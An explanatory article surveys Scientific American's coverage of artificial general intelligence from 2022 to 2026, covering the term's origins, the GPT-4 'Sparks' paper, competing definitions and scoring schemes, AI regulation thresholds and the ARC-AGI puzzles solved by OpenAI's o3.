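# Scientific American on what artificial general intelligence means and whether it has arrived

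## The term AGI, and Scientific American's coverage from 2022 to GPT-4

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with abilities as broad as a human's. People who use the term disagree about how broad and how good those abilities must be, and at which tasks. Scientific American, the popular science magazine, has covered this debate several times since 2022 in essays, features, interviews and podcasts, and its writers do not share one view. Most of the argument is about large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

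An LLM is a neural network, a program whose structure loosely imitates the connected cells of a brain, and its developers train it to predict the next piece of text. In Scientific American's 2023 podcast *Should We Care About AI’s Emergent Abilities?*, the science writer George Musser compared the training to a fill-in-the-blank game in which the network sees part of a text and has to supply the rest. He argued that to do this well, the network must learn grammar and then a good deal about the world. Further training gets it to answer in dialogue.

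Researchers mostly compare such systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The computing pioneer Alan Turing proposed an older measure, the Turing test, in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges text messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart.

### Where the term came from

Scientific American has printed three accounts of the origin of "AGI". *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (November 2025), by Deni Ellis Béchard, credits the physicist Mark Gubrud with introducing the term in 1997. In *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says the term caught on in reaction to narrow successes such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion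 Garry Kasparov. She says some researchers felt that colleagues who trained computers on single games had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) describes "AGI" as a rallying term for outsiders like Ben Goertzel, who wanted to build thinking machines in the 1990s, when money and interest were scarce and, as Goertzel recalls, "people thought you were a nutcase".

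These accounts are compatible, because the man who first used the phrase had little to do with its spread. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud (1997) warned that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence could set off a new arms race between rough equals. He defined such systems as ones that could replace human brains in running a mine or a factory, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle, and said they did not have to be conscious. A contributor to Stack Exchange quotes part of this definition.

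Goertzel gave his account in 2011, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book under the working title "Real AI", which he thought too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for a better one. Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term but preferred it to "strong AI", which implied that everyone else's systems were "weak" and already had a different meaning in philosophy. Someone pointed him to Gubrud's paper only after he had adopted the term. *Artificial general intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) presented it as the name for a body of work that had lacked one.

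Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Germany who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American that the term AGI was "a pejorative". It divided researchers into those who pursued the real goal and those whose limited aims supposedly did not matter, although some of the limited work, such as that on games, later helped advance machine intelligence. Goertzel conceded in 2011 that "general" was a problematic word, because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

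### Marcus's essay of June 2022

By 2022 companies had made AGI, once an outsiders' term, their goal. In May of that year DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, released Gato, a single system that could handle many different tasks, and one of its executives boasted that "the game is over" in the quest for AGI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the field, replied in Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*. He thought human-level AI was "likely decades" away. He defined it as a system that could understand the true meaning of articles and videos and deal with unexpected obstacles and interruptions.

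Marcus based his case on specific failures. Gato's first caption for a photograph of a baseball pitcher who had just thrown the ball was right, but its second described a man throwing a ball at a pitcher, and its third added a batter and a catcher who were not in the picture. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, could not tell a red cube on a blue cube from a blue cube on a red one. When Google researchers asked their own generator, Imagen, for a horse riding an astronaut, it produced astronauts riding horses. The most serious case was a Tesla on autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign in the middle of the road and slowed only when the driver intervened. Marcus thought the car's software could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but could not handle the combination.

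He traced such errors to three flaws in deep learning, the method all these systems use to train large neural networks. It finds superficial patterns rather than conceptual ones, its results are hard to interpret, and those results are hard to use in other processes, such as memory and reasoning. He also complained that the biggest research teams were now in corporations, which put out press releases where academics would have faced peer review. If unreliability persisted, he warned, investment would dry up.

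Four years later, some items on the list have held up better than others. Marcus also mocked GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, for struggling with basic arithmetic, which the leading models no longer do. He counted digital agents among the products that companies demonstrate and never deliver, but agents now do long stretches of software work. The third flaw has also become less serious, since LLMs can use other programs for tasks they handle poorly. Investors did not lose patience, and in September 2026 Musser wrote that the term AGI had steered trillions of dollars.

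It is less clear whether image generators still fail as they did with the horse and the astronaut. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière recounts asking one for a pelican riding a bicycle, which it drew well. When he asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it kept drawing the pelican on the bicycle. A seven-year-old girl who had never had such a request before drew the reversed scene straight away. The generator's mistake is the same kind as the one from 2022, but one anecdote about one model doesn't show how common the failure still is. The baseball caption and the stop sign are harder to follow up because each was a single event.

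Marcus's complaint about reliability, that AI systems handle familiar arrangements but struggle with unusual ones, still has some force. Millière's image generator had exactly this problem. The complaint is harder to make against agents that finish long software tasks, since a long task offers many chances to go wrong. Nobody can judge the estimate of "decades" yet. OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived or be imminent, but a company's announcement does not establish that a system handles the unexpected dependably, which is Marcus's standard.

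### The "Sparks" paper

Nine months after the essay, Marcus had a new example of the publishing habits he disliked. In March 2023 OpenAI announced GPT-4, and researchers at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, published a 155-page paper called *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. The lead author, former Princeton professor Sébastien Bubeck, and his team had spent months with an early version of GPT-4 that had not yet been fine-tuned to avoid hate speech and misinformation. They concluded that this version was an early and still incomplete AGI system. According to Axios' *Where AI evolves from here* (2023), they claimed it could solve new and difficult tasks across mathematics, coding, vision, medicine, law and psychology "without needing any special prompting".

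The team took its definition of intelligence from a statement that 52 psychologists signed in 1994. The statement describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience.

Bubeck explained the method that month in an interview on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). He said the team could not rely on the usual benchmarks because nobody on it knew what was in GPT-4's training data. Google had hidden a code in its benchmark suite BIG-bench to help detect whether a model had been trained on the material, and GPT-4 could reproduce the code. Exams for people were also flawed because they were designed for test-takers with human traits. So the team asked odd questions whose answers they did not expect to exist online.

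The best known of these was a request to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams in mathematical papers. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew a crude but recognisable unicorn, with head, horn, legs and tail. Bubeck was confident that no one had ever posted a TikZ unicorn, and said that further experiments confirmed the model had made the drawing by itself. Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a syndicated New York Times report, describes a follow-up in which the researchers deleted the code that drew the horn and GPT-4 restored it when asked to turn the picture back into a unicorn. This is better evidence than the first drawing, because the model has to work out which shapes in the code make up the head, and a memorised unicorn would be of little help.

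In a second puzzle, the researchers asked GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that the pile would stay up. GPT-4 proposed laying the eggs on the book in three spaced rows and setting the laptop on them, screen down and keyboard up, to make a flat platform for the next layer. The researchers had thought the answer would require an intuitive sense of the physical world, which a model that learns from text might be expected to lack.

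They also gave GPT-4 mock interviews for software engineering jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta. It passed them all, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the website that hosted the test. Bubeck warned against concluding that GPT-4 could do the jobs. Employers don't check in interviews whether a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, because people do, so GPT-4's score doesn't show whether it would.

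Bubeck was just as specific about GPT-4's failures. It could solve Olympiad-level problems but make mistakes when adding two numbers. Asking it to write out each step helped, but it often skipped one. It was worse at planning. Bubeck's favourite demonstration starts from a sum such as 3 × 7 + 21 × 27 = 588 and asks which single digit to change to reach a given total, such as 595. A person tries the digits in turn and finds that replacing the 3 with a 4 adds seven. GPT-4 picked a digit more or less at random and wrote that it would work. Since an LLM produces text one word after another, the wrong guess became part of the text it was continuing, and it made further errors to justify the first. Bubeck called these limitations very serious. Planning is also part of the paper's own definition of intelligence.

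He said GPT-4 had not met another threshold, the ability to discover new knowledge. A model would demonstrate that ability unambiguously, he said, by proving theorems beyond human mathematicians, such as the Riemann hypothesis. He thought it plausible but not certain that a future model would get that far.

Critics in 2023 mainly questioned whether the paper counted as science. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University told the New York Times that big companies were turning research papers into PR pitches. He noted that the paper acknowledges in its introduction that its approach is "subjective and informal" and may not meet rigorous scientific standards. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because the public version of GPT-4 was, according to Microsoft, less powerful than the one the team had used. Other critics objected that general intelligence requires familiarity with the physical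 world.

Marcus called the paper a press release "masquerading as science". He thought the phrase "early (yet still incomplete)" was so loose that it could apply to a pocket calculator or Siri. His more serious objection was that OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data, so nobody could tell whether its answers came from reasoning or from similar material in that data. He also reported that OpenAI had begun to feed users' experiments back into training, so a question might no longer be new to the model once somebody had asked it.

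Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, answered only part of this. They said they had been unsure how to describe what they saw and chose "sparks" because they thought the word would capture other researchers' imagination. Bubeck largely agreed with Marcus about the training data: he did not know what was in it, so he had picked strange questions. Such questions make word-for-word copying unlikely, but without the data no one can tell how close the nearest training example was. The drawings and stacking plans are therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could recombine what it had absorbed, but much weaker evidence of how far it could go beyond that material.

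### How the magazine covered GPT-4

Scientific American briefly mentioned the paper in its first podcast on GPT-4, *What You Need to Know about GPT‑4*, in the spring of 2023. Sophie Bushwick, then the magazine's technology editor, said that one researcher had claimed "glimmers of AGI" in GPT-4 and that the paper had drawn a lot of criticism. The paper's word was "sparks", and it had more than one author. Bushwick did not expect this type of model to become AGI, because "there's no mind behind it, just the illusion of one". She was impressed by its exam results, including a score in the 90th percentile on a simulated bar exam, but alarmed that it made things up. It had falsely accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a news article that did not exist.

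Bushwick argues that GPT-4 has no mind, but most definitions of AGI concern abilities. Gubrud excluded consciousness from the requirements for AGI in 1997. Her argument therefore leaves open how broad GPT-4's competence is and where that competence comes from.

Musser took up the second of these questions later in 2023 in a long Scientific American feature, *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*. It was about emergent abilities, which he defined as things a model can do without having been directly trained to do them. (Other writers use the phrase for abilities that appear only once a model is large enough.) The linguist Emily Bender had called LLMs "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch together likely sequences of words. Musser collected experiments that were hard to reconcile with that description, and he relied mainly on two of them.

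Kenneth Li of Harvard University and his colleagues built a small copy of the GPT network and trained it on millions of games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. The network received the games only as sequences of moves in text form. Musser says in the feature that it became a nearly perfect player, but in the podcast he says only that it played according to the rules. To find out whether the network was keeping track of the board or merely continuing familiar strings of moves, the researchers trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to read the first one's activity layer by layer. They found a pattern that matched the positions of the pieces, though in a convoluted form.

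A match of this kind could be a by-product that plays no part in choosing moves. Li's team therefore ran the probe in reverse, altering the network's internal activity to represent a slightly different board, with a black piece turned white. The network changed its moves to suit the altered board. This result makes the experiment persuasive because it ties the internal board to the network's play. Li's explanation is that working out the rules is the most compact way for a system to store the huge number of games it has to predict. Othello is a small closed world, and an internal board does not imply an equally faithful internal model of kitchens or courtrooms. Musser cites a looser parallel, in which networks that played a text adventure kept an updated internal record of who was holding a key.

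Millière presented the other experiment at a conference at New York University in March 2023. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on) is the sum of the two before it. Millière typed in a program to calculate the 83rd number, which has 17 digits, and GPT returned the correct result. When he asked for the number directly, GPT got it wrong. If the model had simply memorised the number from the Internet, it should have answered the direct question correctly too, so Millière inferred that it was carrying out the program's steps.

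That is surprising, because running such a program means holding the latest numbers while adding them repeatedly, and an LLM has no working memory built for this. OpenAI later offered a plug-in that runs code, but Millière did not use it. He supposes that the model improvised a memory from the mechanism it uses to interpret each word in context. Other researchers have since confirmed the ability to run programs and found that it breaks down when the calculation gets too complex. Their findings make the inference safer, since one right answer and one wrong answer alone could also come from patchy recall.

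Musser turned to Bubeck to explain why next-word prediction should lead to any of this. Bubeck suggested that the more varied the training text, the more general the rules a model must find to account for it, until the texts have nothing in common except that intelligent beings wrote them. At that point, he suggested, the model has to become intelligent to explain the data. Bubeck had told Microsoft Research that this was "kind of a crazy sentence", to be tested over years or decades, but a modest experiment by his group offered some support. It compared a network trained only on systems of linear equations with one that also learned from Wikipedia. The first could solve systems with three variables, like those in its training, but failed with four or five. The second could solve those too. The result supports the idea that variety helps a network to generalise, but it doesn't show that enough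 variety produces intelligence.

Musser stopped short of Bubeck's conclusion. He wrote that for every emergent ability there were plenty of examples of foolishness, and that a small change in the wording of a problem could leave a model unable to solve it. He concluded that LLMs did not yet qualify as AGI. His criticism is close to Marcus's, though the same systems had impressed Musser far more.

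In the podcast he granted that LLMs were general in one sense, since they could discuss almost anything that people had put on the Internet as text. But they made things up, had no stable identity and could not keep learning: "you can't put them through college". He expected developers to add the missing components, such as symbolic reasoning and a feel for physics, as separate modules around the language model, and saw OpenAI's plug-ins as a first step. One researcher had told him that something like an AGI would exist within five years, perhaps at the level of a dog or a rat.

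## The 2024 explainer on whether AGI can be defined and measured

Musser judged in 2023 that LLMs were not yet AGI, but he did not set out exactly what would count. Scientific American took up that problem in 2024 in *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, an explainer based on interviews with computer scientists and psychologists. Mitchell pointed out in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (2024) that large companies and governments were making important decisions based on what they thought AGI would entail. Meanwhile, researchers still argued over whether the term meant anything coherent.

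### From greasing a car to working at a computer

The oldest standard in the explainer dates from 1970, when the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. In the longer quotation from Life magazine, which the Lifeboat Foundation reproduces, he expected a machine to match an average human being in three to eight years. The "coffee test", often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee, which is difficult because the kitchen is unfamiliar.

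OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a much higher bar than Minsky's average person, since the system has to beat people at most paid work, largely by itself. Sam Altman, who runs the company, has been vaguer in public. He said in a 2024 interview that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time and that people would probably disagree even about the year it arrived.

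Minsky's list and the coffee test both require a body. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped this requirement when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Roboticists call this problem Moravec's paradox, first described in 1988, in which tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa. For example, computers could do complex mathematics while most robots could not fold laundry or turn a doorknob. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an Internet connection.

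That change made AGI easier to reach. A system could meet the newer standard and still be unable to grease a car. It is unclear whether OpenAI's charter counts physical tasks, because much paid work is manual. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI*, note that OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, which suggests it did not have manual work in mind. They also object that some abilities people associate with intelligence, such as emotional insight, may have no clear price.

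### Whether intelligence can be general

Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have a general intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single underlying quantity, *g*, explained this. Statisticians estimate *g* by finding the weighted combination of test scores that captures the most variation between people, typically 40 to 60 percent.

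*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern, which is well established, from the claim that a single real capacity causes it. Spearman thought of this capacity as mental energy, and later researchers proposed processing speed or a particular brain network. But the same pattern could arise if different tests draw on overlapping sets of many small abilities, or if abilities strengthen one another as a child develops.

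Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that IQ tests are snapshots of current cultural values and conditions. Schoolchildren now learn programming and calculus, which would have been out of reach for people a few hundred years ago. He argued that they aren't necessarily more intelligent, because humanity has accumulated knowledge and moved its teaching away from skills like growing food. His argument is a good reason not to treat a test score as a fixed amount of intelligence. Still, researchers have found that scores on different tests correlate in many populations and cultures, though common schooling may be part of the cause. Lupyan's point implies that "human-level" AGI is always defined relative to people with a certain education at a certain time.

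Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went further: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." Different problems call for different abilities, she said, and some of these work against each other. Young children's minds change so quickly that they learn fast and flexibly but are poor long-term planners. She expects similar limits in machines and regards AGI as little more than a good marketing slogan.

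Gopnik's argument is strong against the idea that one ability underlies all the others. It is weaker against AGI, because most definitions only require a system to do many tasks to a given standard. A hospital can treat most illnesses without one skill that explains all its cures, and a machine could likewise do many tasks by having many specialised parts. Trade-offs would rule out AGI only if they kept a single system from reaching the standard on most tasks at once. They don't stop ordinary adults from meeting the standard of an ordinary adult, but they are a more serious obstacle if the system has to match specialists in every field.

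Conversely, a group of models can have breadth without *g*. If every model answered every test perfectly, all of them would be as general as the tests could show. But their scores would not differ, so there would be no correlations between tests and no *g*.

Krakauer nonetheless thinks a claim to be approaching AGI should be a claim about correlations, and he looked for a general factor in the benchmark scores of language models released between 2019 and 2025. One factor explained 90 percent of the variation among 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, partly because later models beat earlier ones at everything. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 percent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 percent for those released from September 2024, when developers turned to step-by-step reasoning. The later group contained only four models, so the decline is weak evidence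 at best.

If it is real, a high score on one test has become a worse predictor of a model's other abilities. Mitchell doubted the SAT and the bar exam as benchmarks for much the same reason that Bubeck distrusted GPT-4's interview scores. A machine can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could.

### DeepMind's levels

Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind avoided the argument about *g* by grading systems on two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The team gave the examples in this table in 2023.

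| Level | Human comparison | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Online services that pass tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None yet |
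| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, AlphaZero | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

AlphaGo is a Virtuoso narrow system because it plays one game at least as well as 99 percent of skilled players. Its successor, AlphaZero, is one level higher because no human can match it. The ChatGPT of 2023 wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but its mathematics and factual accuracy were only Emerging. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on *most* tasks, so ChatGPT was an "Emerging AGI". A calculator beats everyone at arithmetic but belongs at Level 0 because it isn't AI, so that level depends on what a system is, not how well it performs.

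The team also insists on judging results rather than mechanisms, arguing that what a machine can do is easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. Scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine, so a definition that required it would be unusable. Morris told Scientific American that how LLMs produce their answers is an important scientific question, but that she and her co-authors wanted to "acknowledge the practicality of what's happening".

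The team also counts what a system *could* do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, since law or public opinion might keep a capable system out of use. It wants tests to resemble tasks that people value in real life. It prefers a series of levels to a single threshold, which lets it fit rival definitions into one scheme. Two computer scientists who wrote in 2023 that AGI had already arrived were describing Emerging AGI, while OpenAI's charter describes something closer to Virtuoso. Some of the disagreement over whether AGI exists is therefore about which level to call AGI. Even Competent AGI is a demanding standard, because no single person is as good as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks, from translation to tax law.

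Scientific American criticized the scheme for not specifying the tasks, how many of them a system must perform to count as general, or how to establish human skill levels for comparison. Morris and colleagues had raised the questions about tasks themselves and left them open. They expected the threshold to be a very high percentage of tasks but declined to set a figure. The criticism about human skill is only partly fair, because from Level 2 upward they compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. For writing English, for example, they count only literate, fluent speakers. But they don't say how much skill is enough or how to recruit the sample.

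Later critics have raised further objections. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel offer five grades of generality in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they did so because DeepMind's scheme had only "narrow" and "general". *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that nobody has set rules for changing the levels or the choice of benchmarks, so whoever revises them can do so as they like.

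### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus, tries to supply the missing list. It defines AGI as a system at least as versatile and skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult. Its categories come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing many decades of human test results and which underlies most modern IQ tests. Each of the ten abilities is worth ten points, and a score of 100 means AGI.

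| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The tests behind the scores are often simple. An examiner might ask what happens when a glass bottle falls on concrete, or check whether the system can recall the gist of a story it was given earlier. The scores exclude physical skills and specialised professional knowledge, so a score of 100 would not mean a system could take over most jobs.

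The breakdown is more informative than the total. GPT-5 gained most of its points in mathematics, reasoning and hearing, and it still scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Musser described this weakness in 2023 when he said that nobody could put an LLM through college. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights let other abilities make up for such a gap. A system with 90 percent for speed and no lasting memory still earns nine points for its speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes a measure that penalises imbalance instead of the plain average, which cuts GPT-5's score to about 24 percent. Such a penalty can also hide progress. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero for both models because each scored zero for memory storage.

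Nobody seems to have settled how 2026 models would score. In August 2026, the website Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4 to do better, especially on memory if suitable software surrounded it, but doubted that it would reach 100. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4. When Nvidia's chief executive declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, Marcus answered with ten tasks from one of his bets rather than the definition he had co-written, as Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* points out.

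In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at DeepMind give a different list of ten abilities, which includes attention, social cognition and metacognition. They treat speed separately. They propose giving a system and a sample of people the same unpublished tasks, having an outside party audit the results, and reporting a profile across the ten abilities. The people would be a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This answers Scientific American's criticism, but it also changes the standard, since a system that programs only as well as a middling programmer would beat most adults at programming. The published profiles are of hypothetical systems, and the researchers say that good tests are still lacking for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition.

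### Whether AGI is a good goal

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) raise objections that a better test would not resolve. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that vague goals make for bad science because no result can refute them. They also argue that promising generality lets developers put off deciding what a tool is for and whom it should serve, and that financial interests can set the goal before anyone has justified it. Their examples of financial influence are the charter's emphasis on economic value and a reported agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that tied AGI to profits.

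They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to give more people a say in choosing them. They concede that DeepMind's levels reduce some of the confusion, but they reply that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want one unifying vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the words "intelligence" and "general" will encourage hype however carefully someone defines them.

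The Hendrycks score answers the complaint about refutation, since anyone can repeat the tests and dispute the result. The complaint about values still stands, because giving memory and speed ten points each is a judgement about what matters, and the dispute over averages shows how much depends on it. The claim that talk of AGI makes research worse is harder to assess, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues support it with examples and have no similar field that doesn't use the term for comparison.

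Todd defends the human-level threshold for a different reason. He argues that a system with narrower abilities than people remains a tool, whereas one that could do nearly everything would be more like an addition to the workforce, with far larger economic effects. Someone who accepts this as a reason to watch for AGI could still think it a poor research goal. Todd also recommends naming more precise milestones where possible, such as the automation of coding or AI research.

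### AGI in regulation

Lawmakers need a definition that courts can apply. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that a regulation to fit every definition of AGI is "simply impossible". The definition lawmakers choose could determine which systems a law covers and who is responsible for what those systems do: the developer, the people who compiled the training data, the user or even the machine. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 348*, had hoped that policymakers could refer to DeepMind's levels, because they are based on comparisons with human performance.

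Two prominent laws avoid the term AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes a model does if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, covers "frontier" models above 10^26. Both thresholds avoid Wang's difficulty, since a developer can count calculations without deciding what intelligence is.

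Generality still matters, because both thresholds apply only to models built for a wide range of tasks, though neither law requires those models to match a human. The number of calculations used to train a model also doesn't measure what it can do, so a more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model below the threshold. The EU's law allows for this by letting the European Commission designate such a model on other grounds, including how many tasks it can do without further training and how well it can learn new ones.

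## The ARC-AGI puzzles, from o3 in 2024 to GPT-6 Astra in 2026

In 2017 Marcus complained in Scientific American's *The Search for a New Test of Artificial Intelligence* that a chatbot could pass the Turing test by dodging questions. The article described four possible replacements, including ambiguous sentences that take common sense to interpret, science exams for schoolchildren and a building task for robots.

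In 2019, François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of small coloured-grid puzzles, as another replacement. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation now calls it ARC-AGI-1 and has added two successors. People find most of the puzzles fairly easy, but AI systems made little progress on them for five years.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

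Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce that skill by giving a program enough built-in knowledge or training data. Such a program can be excellent at chess and useless at everything else. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a more general ability to learn it.

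Chollet therefore defined a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience) and how far the test differs from the practice (generalisation difficulty). A system scores higher if it can handle unfamiliar situations without much knowledge or practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and practise for the same time, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

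Like Gopnik, Chollet doubted that any intelligence is completely general. People are good at finding the shortest route between a few points but bad at finding the longest, probably because evolution prepared them for navigation. He thought it made sense to compare a machine's range and efficiency with a human's, but not to pursue general intelligence in an absolute sense. He did not present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but it accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence.

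ARC turns the definition into a test. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and in each pair a hidden rule changes the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. The illustration below is modelled on one of Chollet's puzzles, with R for a red square, B for a blue one and dots for empty squares.

```
             Input        Output

Example 1    . . . .      . . . .
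             R . . B      . . R B
             . . . .      . . . .

Example 2    . . . .      . . . .
             B . . R      B R . .
             . . . .      . . . .

Test         . R . .         ?
             . . . .
             . B . .
```

The rule "the red square moves towards blue until they touch" fits both examples and works in the test, so in the answer red is in the middle row, directly above blue. After the first example, a person might guess that red moves right, but the second example rules that out. "Red moves two squares towards blue" also fits both examples, but in the test it would put red on top of blue.

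Real puzzles are usually larger, with grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and as many as ten colours. To get credit, the solver must choose the right size for the output grid and fill in every square correctly. The puzzles assume only knowledge that Chollet believed people have from birth or soon after, such as that objects persist, small quantities can be counted and shapes can be symmetrical. He left out language, and he kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers could not prepare for them.

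### OpenAI's o3 and what it cost

In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a "reasoning model" that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7 percent on a set of 100 unpublished puzzles within a $10,000 limit on computing costs. With about 172 times as much computing, it scored 87.5 percent. GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored 5 percent. According to Jones's Nature feature *How should we test AI for human-level intelligence?* (2025), the previous best score for any AI system was 55.5 percent.

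OpenAI had trained o3 on 300 of the 400 public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without this training, so it could not tell how much the training had helped.

In the cheaper of the two runs, o3 tried each puzzle six times, and in the more expensive one it tried 1,024 times. ARC Prize has revised its cost estimates twice, each time using the price of a different OpenAI model. In the table, the first two figures for 1,024 attempts are the cheaper run's cost multiplied by 172.

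| Date of estimate | Cost per puzzle, 6 attempts | Cost per puzzle, 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $20 | About $3,400 |
| March 2025 | $200 | About $34,000 |
| December 2025 | $26 | $4,560 |

At the March 2025 price, the cheaper run would have cost about $20,000 in total, twice the limit it had qualified under. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle. The amount of text o3 generated is a steadier measure because it doesn't change with the price. o3 produced about 335,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per puzzle in the cheaper run and 57 million in the other.

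### Chollet and Mitchell on o3

Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough", but he did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. In his view, an ordinary LLM stores millions of small programs and retrieves whichever one suits the prompt, so it fails when none does. He believed o3 could build a new program for a new puzzle by searching through many possible series of steps. He was guessing, since OpenAI had revealed little about how o3 worked. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thought o3 might be a single language model generating text, with no separate search procedure.

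Mitchell was less impressed. She wrote on Bluesky that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose". In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, published the day after the announcement, she withdrew the phrase "brute-force" because a trained model was guiding the search intelligently. But she still objected to the amount of computing. She had admired ARC as a challenge for AI because a solver was supposed to need little training on the puzzles, few examples and, ideally, little computation.

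Chollet's own definition only partly supports her. It counts knowledge and practice, and he mentioned computing only as something others might add. He had also assumed systems would have access to the training puzzles. o3 therefore succeeded under the original rules.

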